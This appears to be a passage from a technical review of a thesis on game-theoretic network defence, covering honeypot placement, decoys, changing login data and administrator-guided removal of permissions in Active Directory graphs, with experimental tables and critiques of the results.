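The fitted curve was S-shaped (γ greater than 1), so people gave too much weight to high probabilities and too little to low and medium ones. With δ = 1 and γ = 2, a 30% chance of meeting a patrol feels like 16%, and an 80% chance feels like 94%. Thin coverage therefore deters attackers less than it should. People who had succeeded against a target also tended to attack similar ones in the next round, while those who had failed tended to avoid them.

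### Honeypots that the attacker can or cannot see

Ngo's thesis compares informed and uninformed attackers on Active Directory graphs. The defender places a limited number of honeypots on nodes, and an attacker who touches one fails. The honeypots are the only danger in this model because edges have no failure or detection probabilities.

The "simple" attacker has a map of the network but cannot recognise honeypots. It picks at random one of the shortest paths from its entry node to Domain Admin (DA), so its success probability is the share of those paths without a honeypot. The "competent" attacker sees every honeypot and walks around them. It succeeds with certainty unless the honeypots cut its entry node off completely. If a fraction φ of attackers are competent, the defender minimises the sum over entry nodes i of

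φ × R_i + (1 − φ) × y_i / Y_i

where R_i is 1 if a route free of honeypots remains and 0 otherwise, Y_i is the number of shortest paths from i to DA, and y_i is the number without a honeypot.

The best honeypot placement depends on the type of attacker. Suppose two departments each have only four paths to DA, all the same length, with three running through a main server and one through a backup server. The defender has two honeypots. Placing one on each main server limits the simple attacker's success rate to 25% but does nothing against the competent attacker. Placing both in one department cuts it off and leaves the other open, so each type of attacker succeeds half the time. The second plan is better if more than a third of attackers are competent.

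Ngo finds the best placement with a mixed-integer program. DA has a path count of 1, and the count for every other node is the sum of the counts for the nodes it leads to, unless it holds a honeypot, in which case the count is 0. "Unless" is not a linear condition. The program therefore uses a variable B_i, which is 1 if node i holds a honeypot, and a variable v_i for the sum over the next nodes, and requires

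- y_i ≤ v_i
- y_i ≤ Y_i × (1 − B_i)
- y_i ≥ v_i − Y_i × B_i

When B_i = 1, the second line forces y_i to be 0, and when B_i = 0, the first and third lines force it to equal v_i. Counting paths this way ends only if the graph has no cycles, and a graph made up only of shortest paths has none. For the competent attacker, the program adds the constraint R_i ≥ R_j − B_i for every edge from i to j, so a node without a honeypot can reach DA if any next node can.

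The problem is NP-hard against the simple attacker and W[1]-hard in the number of honeypots against the competent attacker. The second proof uses entry nodes that each have two routes to DA, so the defender needs two honeypots to cut off an entry node. For example, four honeypots can cut off at most six entry nodes, and only if every pair of honeypots shares an entry node. Finding four places for such honeypots means finding a clique, a group of nodes that are all linked to each other, which is a standard hard problem.

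The synthetic graphs in the experiments were nevertheless easy to solve, probably because they are close to trees. Ngo tested six of them and averaged the results over ten trials. Each test used 50 entry nodes drawn at random and ten honeypots that could be placed only on computers. Each cell on the right of the table gives the simple attacker's success rate, then the competent attacker's, in per cent.

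| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Plan for simple attackers | Plan for an even mix | Plan for competent attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2000 | 5,997 | 18,795 | 23.3 / 68.2 | 30.3 / 35.6 | 31.3 / 35.4 |
| R4000 | 12,001 | 45,780 | 27.9 / 85.6 | 42.1 / 53.6 | 45.2 / 53.0 |
| ADX05 | 1,624 | 6,955 | 13.5 / 95.8 | 17.0 / 79.4 | 49.2 / 67.0 |
| ADX10 | 3,123 | 15,767 | 14.4 / 99.2 | 40.9 / 63.0 | 46.8 / 60.6 |
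| ADU10 | 13,834 | 94,878 | 54.7 / 100 | 54.7 / 100 | 91.2 / 98.4 |
| ADU100 | 137,315 | 1,490,766 | 60.2 / 100 | 60.2 / 100 | 85.1 / 100 |

Planning for a simple attacker, who cannot see honeypots, is risky because the real attacker may be able to see them. On ADX10, this plan holds the simple attacker's success rate to 14%, but competent attackers, who can see the honeypots, succeed 99% of the time. Planning for competent attackers can weaken the defence against the simple one. On ADX05, it lets the simple attacker succeed 49% of the time, when that rate could have been held to 13.5%. Planning for an even mix is a good compromise there. Compared with planning for the simple attacker alone, it raises the simple attacker's success rate by 3.5 points and lowers the competent attacker's by 16. On ADU100, which imitates the size of a real university's network, ten visible honeypots give no protection.

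The gap between the two attackers comes partly from what they know and partly from how they choose routes. The simple attacker picks at random among the shortest paths, while the competent one will take any detour. An uninformed attacker who preferred quiet side routes might do better than the simple attacker did.

Against the simple attacker, the shortcut of repeatedly placing a honeypot on the node that lies on the most shortest paths matched the optimum on four of the graphs and came within about one point on the other two. The integer program needed about 15 seconds to plan for this attacker on the largest graph. Against the competent attacker, a greedy method that starts with the entry nodes that are easiest to cut off did much worse on some graphs, leaving 54% on R2000, where the optimum was 35%.

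Elsewhere in the thesis, the attacker sees all the decoys, and the defender uses them as alarms on a network whose edges appear and disappear. The defender tries to maximise the time between the first alarm and the attacker reaching DA. This time counts as zero if any route avoids the decoys, so the defender has to cover every route. A decoy the attacker knows about can still be useful if no route avoids it. Suppose the last step only becomes possible when an administrator logs in at 5 p.m. A careless attacker who touches the decoy at 9 a.m. gives the defender eight hours to respond, while one who knows about it waits until 4 p.m. and still gives the defender one hour.

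### When the attacker has something to hide

Hidden information can also work against a defender that reacts to what the attacker does. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) studies an attacker who crosses a grid towards a goal. The attacker plans with a simplified map that divides the grid into regions, and must follow the same rule for choosing a direction everywhere within a region. One type of attacker has a map that is detailed near the start and coarse near the goal, and the other type has the reverse. The defender doesn't know which type it faces, so it watches the first six moves and then places one of two barriers, each suited to one type.

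The order of play is the reverse of the Active Directory game. The attacker is the leader and commits to a strategy, and the defender replies. Guan and colleagues solve the game as an optimisation problem in which products of variables appear. At one point on the grid, type 1 goes up with probability 0.358, as type 2 would, and otherwise turns right. A defender who starts with even odds and sees the upward path concludes that the attacker is type 1 with probability

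0.5 × 0.358 / (0.5 × 0.358 + 0.5) = 0.264

At exactly these odds, either barrier leaves the attacker an expected payoff of −0.141, so the defender can choose between them at random. The attacker loses 0.1 for every step and gains 1 at the goal. Its expected payoff is −0.978 if the defender knows its type from the start and −0.841 if the attacker can conceal its type, an improvement of 14%.

Attackers don't always benefit from concealing their type. When the defender starts out 80% sure that the attacker is type 2, both types take the same path without randomising. The figures come from a single small grid with two barriers, so they show how the mechanism works but give little indication of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Intruders have a reason to disguise themselves in this way if a company moves its defences in response to alarms, but not if it fixes its configuration before the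 attack starts.

### Decoys against learners and people

Unlimited training can teach an attacker to avoid a hidden defence without anyone noticing. Suppose a simulator places a trap on edge b in every attack but leaves it out of the state that the attacker observes. An untrained attacker that tries b first is caught every time, so it learns to play a and then c instead, as it would if it had known about the trap from the start. What the attacker effectively sees therefore depends on what the simulator changes between attacks as well as on what the state contains.

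| Trap during training | Shown in the state? | What the attacker learns to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on b | No | a, then c | 0.61 |
| On a or b by coin toss, redrawn each attack | Yes | avoid the trap | 0.69 on average |
| On a or b by coin toss, redrawn each attack | No | c | 0.55 |
| None in training, then on b in the test | No | b first | 0 |

A researcher who trains an attacker against a fixed set of decoys is measuring an informed attacker, even if the decoys are unlabelled, because the attacker can learn which they are during training. To measure an attacker that knows only the decoy probabilities, the researcher has to redraw the decoys for every attack.

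*Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) adds honeypots and other decoys to CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks on a company network. In its tests, the progress of reinforcement-learning attackers depended on the number and location of the decoys. This agrees with the three-edge example, where moving a single trap from c to b lowers the unsuspecting attacker's result from 0.75 to 0.

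Human attackers bring their own expectations, which the Tularosa study tested on professionals. More than 130 red-teamers, whose job is to attack networks with the owner's permission, carried out a penetration test. The researchers divided them into four groups by varying whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that deception might be present. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter et al., 2021) reports that, compared with the group that had no decoys and no warning, attackers who faced decoys and had been warned were the most affected.

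The three-edge example would have suggested otherwise, because a warning there helps an attacker who faces a trap on b. It raises the success probability from 0 to 0.55 if the attacker also knows the odds. But the warning in the experiment did not tell anyone where the decoys were, and a professional who distrusts every machine may waste a lot of time on real ones. A similar effect can occur in the model even when there is no trap. An attacker who wrongly believes that a coin toss has put a trap on a or b will choose c and succeed with probability 0.55, instead of 0.805 on the open network. A false rumour of a trap would then reduce the attacker's success probability by 0.255 for as long as attackers believed it.

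## What data from real networks add

Almost all the Active Directory results so far come from generated networks, because real directories are too sensitive to share. Ngo's thesis uses some real data: one organisation's complete directory, the edge counts of a university's directory, and login records from working networks. These data suggest that real directories are larger and more open to attack than the generated ones, and that their logins follow much narrower patterns.

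### How open a real directory is

Microsoft advises companies to sort accounts and machines into tiers. Tier 0 holds the most powerful accounts, including Domain Admin (DA). Tier 1 holds servers and the accounts of the people who run them, and Tier 2 holds the rest. Nothing in a lower tier should control anything in a higher one, and higher-tier administrators should never log in to lower-tier machines, where their credentials may stay in memory. If a company always kept both rules, no ordinary account would have a path to DA and the defender would have nothing to block.

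In practice, directories stop following these rules over time. Administrators grant too much access under pressure, old permissions stay in place, and some people have jobs that span two tiers. Ngo cites a 2025 report by Atkinson in which about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to Tier 0. That figure doesn't measure how risky the paths are, so a user whose only path runs past a closely watched server counts as much as one with an easy route.

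In the generated graphs, a smaller share of nodes seems able to reach DA. In one of Ngo's, only 72 of 482 users (15%) remained after preprocessing removed entry points with no route to DA. On the 500-computer graphs that Goel and her co-authors solved exactly, 7% of all nodes could reach DA. The three percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but if the survey is even roughly typical, a real intruder has far more places to start than the 20 in the experiments with trained attackers.

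Real directories can also be much bigger. The organisation's directory in the thesis has 125,444 nodes and 1,195,432 edges, about 26 times as many edges as the largest graph on which anyone in this line of work has trained a reinforcement-learning attacker. It has 9.5 edges per node, compared with 3.8 on that graph. Extra edges usually add non-splitting paths, and both the exact and learned methods depend on there being few of them. Goel and colleagues describe real directories as having dense cycles. Their reduction would still be correct on such a directory, but it might not shrink the graph enough to help.

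In a graph with only MemberOf, AdminTo and HasSession edges, an intruder can get from one person's account to another's only by stealing credentials from a computer. Real directories also record who may reset someone's password, add members to a group or change an object's security settings. If a help-desk account can reset an administrator's password, an intruder with the help-desk account can take over the administrator's account without going through a computer. A defender who planned on a graph with only the first three edge types would never consider blocking that permission.

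The biggest gap is the probabilities of failure and detection, which none of the real data provides. These probabilities are still invented for the game with a reinforcement-learning attacker.

### Who logs in where

In the three-edge graphs, HasSession edges change most. Such an edge appears when someone logs in to a computer and disappears when they log out. A snapshot of the university's network, taken at two o'clock on an October afternoon, contained 1,151,962 edges, of which only 4,039 were sessions. But a single session can complete a route to DA. If a domain administrator uses one computer daily and another only in emergencies, a typical snapshot will miss the session on the second.

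Ngo first tested the effect of such changes on an artificial graph, where each possible login was on or off with equal probability. The defender chose honeypots using sample snapshots, and Ngo then tested the plan on 100,000 new ones. The set-up gives a budget of 20 honeypots, but the discussion of the results mentions ten. The table gives the success rates of the simple and competent attackers. As before, only the competent one can see the honeypots.

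| How the defender planned | Simple attacker | Competent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| From one snapshot | 79.6% | 97.2% |
| From 10 random snapshots together | 74.3% | 90.3% |
| From 100 random snapshots together | 73.3% | 88.9% |
| From 100 snapshots chosen by clustering | 73.3% | 88.9% |
| By a vote among plans for batches of 100 | 72.9% | 88.9% |
| Estimated lower bound for any plan | 72.4% | 88.9% |

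The defender lost about seven or eight percentage points by planning from a single snapshot. Using ten random snapshots removed most of that loss. More sophisticated ways of choosing or combining snapshots added little. The vote gained only 0.3 points over a random sample, and it took well over two hours of computing compared with three minutes for the random sample.

Ngo computed the lower bound by dividing the test snapshots into batches and finding the best plan for each batch separately. A defender who may switch plans between batches does at least as well as one who must keep the same plan, so the attacker's average success rate over the batches can't exceed its success rate against the best single plan. The bound can be loose. For example, if the only route runs through computer 1 in one snapshot and through computer 2 in the next, a defender with one honeypot can stop every attack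 by moving it, but only half with a fixed plan. In Ngo's tests the bound was nearly tight, probably because the coin tosses made all the batches look alike.

Real logins are far from random. The test allowed about 36,000 login edges, one for every pairing of 72 users with 500 computers. Ngo also obtained 102 days of login records from an organisation with 270 users and 338 computers. These records contain 14,249 sessions, but only 1,015 of the 91,260 possible pairings occurred. People repeatedly used the same few machines, mostly in working hours, and a typical session lasted about eight hours. Sessions also tended to coincide, with nearly 64% of the login edges correlating strongly over time with at least one other edge.

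Ngo then placed these logins on a generated graph of 2,624 nodes. The defender planned using 1,000 snapshots covering about ten days, and the test ran for the next 2,073 hours, or roughly twelve weeks. With ten honeypots, the attackers' average success rate was 5.83%. Realistic logins can't be credited with the whole improvement over the coin-toss version, because the two tests differ in too many other ways, but the coin-toss version clearly gave the intruder far more routes than real login habits would.

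A plan made in the first ten days remained fairly effective. The attacker's success rose and fell with the number of people logged in (a correlation of 0.59), so the network was most exposed during the working day. It also rose noticeably during a burst of new user–computer pairings in the sixth week, and Ngo suspects that these created routes that were not in the planning snapshots. Ngo reports a gap of 4.9 percentage points between the ten-honeypot plan and the optimum, and calls it low. But if the 5.83% is measured on the same scale, the optimum would have been about 0.9%, and the plan left about six times as much risk as the optimum would have.

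A more basic limitation is that Ngo assigned the real users and computers to places in the generated graph at random. This keeps the timing of the logins but loses their link to each user's role, so a receptionist's routine may end up attached to a domain administrator. The resulting graph therefore can't show whether powerful accounts log in on ordinary machines, which is what a defender would most like to learn from such data.

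### An attacker who can wait

Single snapshots also miss routes that never exist all at once, and so understate the risk. Suppose an intruder controls a clerk's computer. On Monday a server administrator logs in there, and on Thursday a domain administrator logs in to the server. No snapshot contains the whole route, but the intruder can take the server administrator's credentials on Monday, move to the server and wait for the domain administrator. If the two logins happened in the opposite order, the intruder would reach the server too late. A graph that merged all the snapshots would show a route in both cases, so it can overstate the risk.

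Ngo's second decoy model gives every edge a list of the times when it exists, and an attack must follow edges in chronological order. The attacker knows both the decoys and the future logins. The defender tries to maximise the time it has to respond between the first alarm and the attacker's arrival at Domain Admin (DA).

The attacker's best reply is easy to compute here because the model is deterministic. For each decoy and each possible hour, the program checks whether the attacker could arrive at that hour without having touched another decoy. If so, it computes the earliest time the attacker could then reach DA. The response time is the shortest interval between touching the first decoy and reaching DA.

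The search for the earliest arrival resembles Dijkstra's algorithm. The attacker can cross a permanent edge at once, but for a login edge the program looks up the next hour when the edge exists. An older, established method lists each edge once for every hour, which is wasteful on a network where nearly all edges are permanent. On a graph of about 3,000 nodes, Ngo's version took 3.4 seconds and the older method took 18.4.

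The defender's problem of placing decoys is NP-hard, and the diversity search that worked for blocking edges often failed outright. Most random placements leave some route without a decoy, which makes the response time zero. A placement that misses one route therefore scores the same as one that misses many, so the search has no score to guide it towards better placements. On one graph, it had found no placement with a response time above zero after two million iterations and almost three days.

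Ngo tried two remedies. One repairs each faulty plan with an integer program. The other checks plans against a short list of attack routes and gives better scores to plans that leave fewer routes uncovered. After each round, it finds routes that beat the current plans and adds them to the list. Letchford and Vorobeychik's exact method grew its list of attack plans in much the same way.

The tests combined generated graphs with real login records, either from a company or from a public data set collected at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each test covered 1,000 hourly snapshots. The defender had 1.5 times the minimum number of decoys needed to cover every route. The table gives the average response time, in time units, for the versions that select plans for diversity.

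| Computers and login records | Plain search | Repair by integer program | Growing list of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000, company | 2.03 | 4.09 | 4.17 |
| 4,000, company | 4.09 | 4.58 | 4.70 |
| 2,000, Los Alamos | 0 | 2.90 | 4.60 |
| 4,000, Los Alamos | 0 | 2.90 | 3.70 |

The growing list did best in all four settings. On graphs modelled on the university's directory at 5% of its size, it achieved only 1.7 and 1.4 units. Selecting for diversity beat selecting by response time alone in 12 of 21 comparisons and lost in the other nine, so it mattered much less than the choice of remedy.

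The model assumes that crossing any edge takes one time unit, so these figures can't be read as hours of warning. A decoy four steps from DA guarantees four units of response time even if the attacker never has to wait for a login, but an intruder with a prepared script might cover those steps in minutes. The measure is reliable only for the part of the response time spent waiting for someone to log in.

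Neither decoy model includes the random failures and detections of the edge-blocking game. Ngo's survey lists a 2024 paper in which Goel and co-authors extended that game to graphs that change over time. Such an extension must specify what penalty, if any, an intruder incurs by waiting. If there is none, the best policy is to wait until a useful login appears, and the achievable reward can only rise as the period grows longer. A small risk of detection for each hour inside the network would limit this, but nobody has measured that probability either.

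### When administrators refuse

The other practical difficulty is that a real security team doesn't have the list of blockable edges that the defender in the game chooses from. Someone would have to check every permission by hand to draw up that list. Normally the security team proposes a few removals and the administrators who run the systems decide whether each is safe.

Refusals can ruin a plan whose blocks were all chosen at once, because a block that is useful only in combination with a refused one is wasted. If administrators approve each of five proposed blocks independently with probability 0.8, they approve all five only 33% of the time. The diversity search can therefore help even if the critic makes no errors, since a defender with 20 different plans of similar quality can look for one that the administrators will accept.

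Dunagan, Zheng and Simon dealt with refusals in their 2009 work introducing the identity snowball attack. Their system, Heat-ray, estimates the cost of removing each edge. As Ngo describes it, the system looks for a low-cost set of edges whose removal would split the graph, and shows it to an administrator, who decides which edges to keep. A learning algorithm then uses those decisions to revise the estimated costs, and the cycle repeats. Goel and colleagues point out that splitting the graph stops an intruder only if the entry nodes and DA are in different pieces.

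Commercial practice is simpler. BloodHound's enterprise version ranks edges by how many nodes can reach Tier 0 through them, and administrators work down the list. Like greedy blocking, ranking single edges misses removals that work only in combination.

In Ngo's model, published at IJCAI in 2025, a program called the wizard shows the administrator a whole attack path, from the lowest tier to Tier 0, and the administrator picks one edge on it to remove. The wizard repeats the question with another path until no paths remain or it reaches a limit on the number of questions. It tries to minimise the expected number of questions, which is the model's measure of human effort.

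Each edge has a confidence score, conf(e), for how readily the administrator would give it up. The probability that the administrator picks edge e on path p is its share of the path's total:

Pr(e | p) = conf(e) / (sum of conf over all edges on p)

A made-up network has two paths, the first with edges x and z and the second with edges y and z. The scores are 1 for x and 3 each for y and z. Removing z closes both paths. If the wizard shows the first path, the administrator picks z with probability 3/4, and otherwise the wizard needs a second question, so the expected number of questions is 1.25. Showing the second path first raises that to 1.5, because the administrator is equally likely to pick y or z. The wizard should therefore start with the path that pairs the shared edge with the lower-scoring edge.

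Finding the best order of questions is #P-hard in general. The exact method handled graphs of up to 17 nodes and 32 edges, so for larger ones Ngo relies on shortcuts, such as looking a few questions ahead among a handful of promising paths. On nine generated graphs with up to 10,070 nodes, the look-ahead method needed between 3.6 and 4.6 questions on average. The smallest possible cut on those graphs is three or four edges, so few of the questions were unnecessary.

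The real directory of 125,444 nodes was considerably harder. Its smallest cut has eight edges, which already exceeds the five blocks allowed in the experiments with trained attackers. A simple method that favours paths likely to lose an edge of the smallest cut took 17.5 questions on average with a limit of 20, and 18.6 with a limit of 30. That is more than twice the size of the cut, compared with at most one and a half times on the generated graphs. Raising the limit added 1.1 questions to the average, and no single run can have added more than ten, so roughly one run in ten must still have had an open path after 20 questions. The other methods came within about half a question of these averages. (The chapter's text says that the look-ahead method was too slow for this directory, yet the results include figures for it.)

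Each of the eighteen questions covers a path of only two or three edges, but answering one properly may require finding out who still depends on a permission, so the full set could take more than an afternoon. The administrators in these tests were simulated and followed the formula above. Ngo also had to guess each node's tier, mostly from its name and from a flag on administrative accounts.

Ngo compared the wizard with an earlier model by Guo and colleagues, which proposes one edge at a time and lets the administrator refuse to remove it. With up to ten questions on one of the largest generated graphs, the wizard closed every path in 487 of 512 trials, compared with 96 for the earlier model. Much of that advantage arises because Ngo's administrator must remove an edge from every path, so enough questions will always disconnect the network. A real administrator may need every edge on a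 path, in which case no order of questions can close it. A wizard that allowed the answer "none of these" could not guarantee disconnection, but it would show the company which paths need a decoy or closer monitoring.

Another model in the thesis is designed to get more information from each answer. It describes every edge by a list of risk features, such as a permission that gives full control, a highly privileged target, or an account that has long been inactive. If the administrator agrees to remove an edge, the program treats every edge with at least the same risk features as removable too, so one answer may settle thousands of edges.

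The assumption that a riskier permission is always easier to give up can fail badly. Many companies keep an emergency account with full control that is used only when everything else fails. This account has all three risk features, but an administrator who agreed to remove full control from an ordinary account would strongly object to removing it from the emergency account.

### Real attackers and the trained one

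Ngo cites an industry survey in which penetration testers fully compromised up to 82% of the networks they assessed. That figure is not directly comparable with simulated success rates, such as the 41% that remained on the 1,000-computer graph after careful blocking. The testers worked with permission and could presumably try again after a setback, and nobody had chosen those networks' configurations by solving a game. The survey confirms that skilled people can usually compromise a network, but it doesn't measure the effect of five well-chosen blocks.

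Automated attackers built on general-purpose language models also differ from the trained attacker in the game. Such an agent first encounters its target during the attack, after its training has finished, whereas the attacker in the 2023 experiments practised millions of times on the same graph it would face. An agent without that practice should usually achieve less than V*(e) in a single attempt.

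An agent with broad knowledge could infer from one strong password that the company enforces a password policy, and stop wasting time on other passwords, whereas the model treats the edges' outcomes as independent. Someone could also run many copies of the agent, but the model allows only one attempt. To account for such attackers, a defender could test the final plan against agents that have never seen the network, as well as the one trained on it. Comparing their scores would help to show how much of the trained attacker's success depends on having practised on that network.

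The simulated success rates in this work can't establish how well a configuration would protect a working network against intruders. Even Ngo's test on the real directory counted questions to a simulated administrator and involved no attacks. On the 1,000-computer graph, careful blocking seems to lower the trained attacker's success from about 52% to 41%. An experiment on a working network would need about 320 independent attacks on each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level, whereas the Tularosa study recruited a little over 130 professionals in total. A smaller trial could still detect larger effects, or record how far each attacker got and how soon the defenders noticed, which gives more information per attack than success or failure alone.
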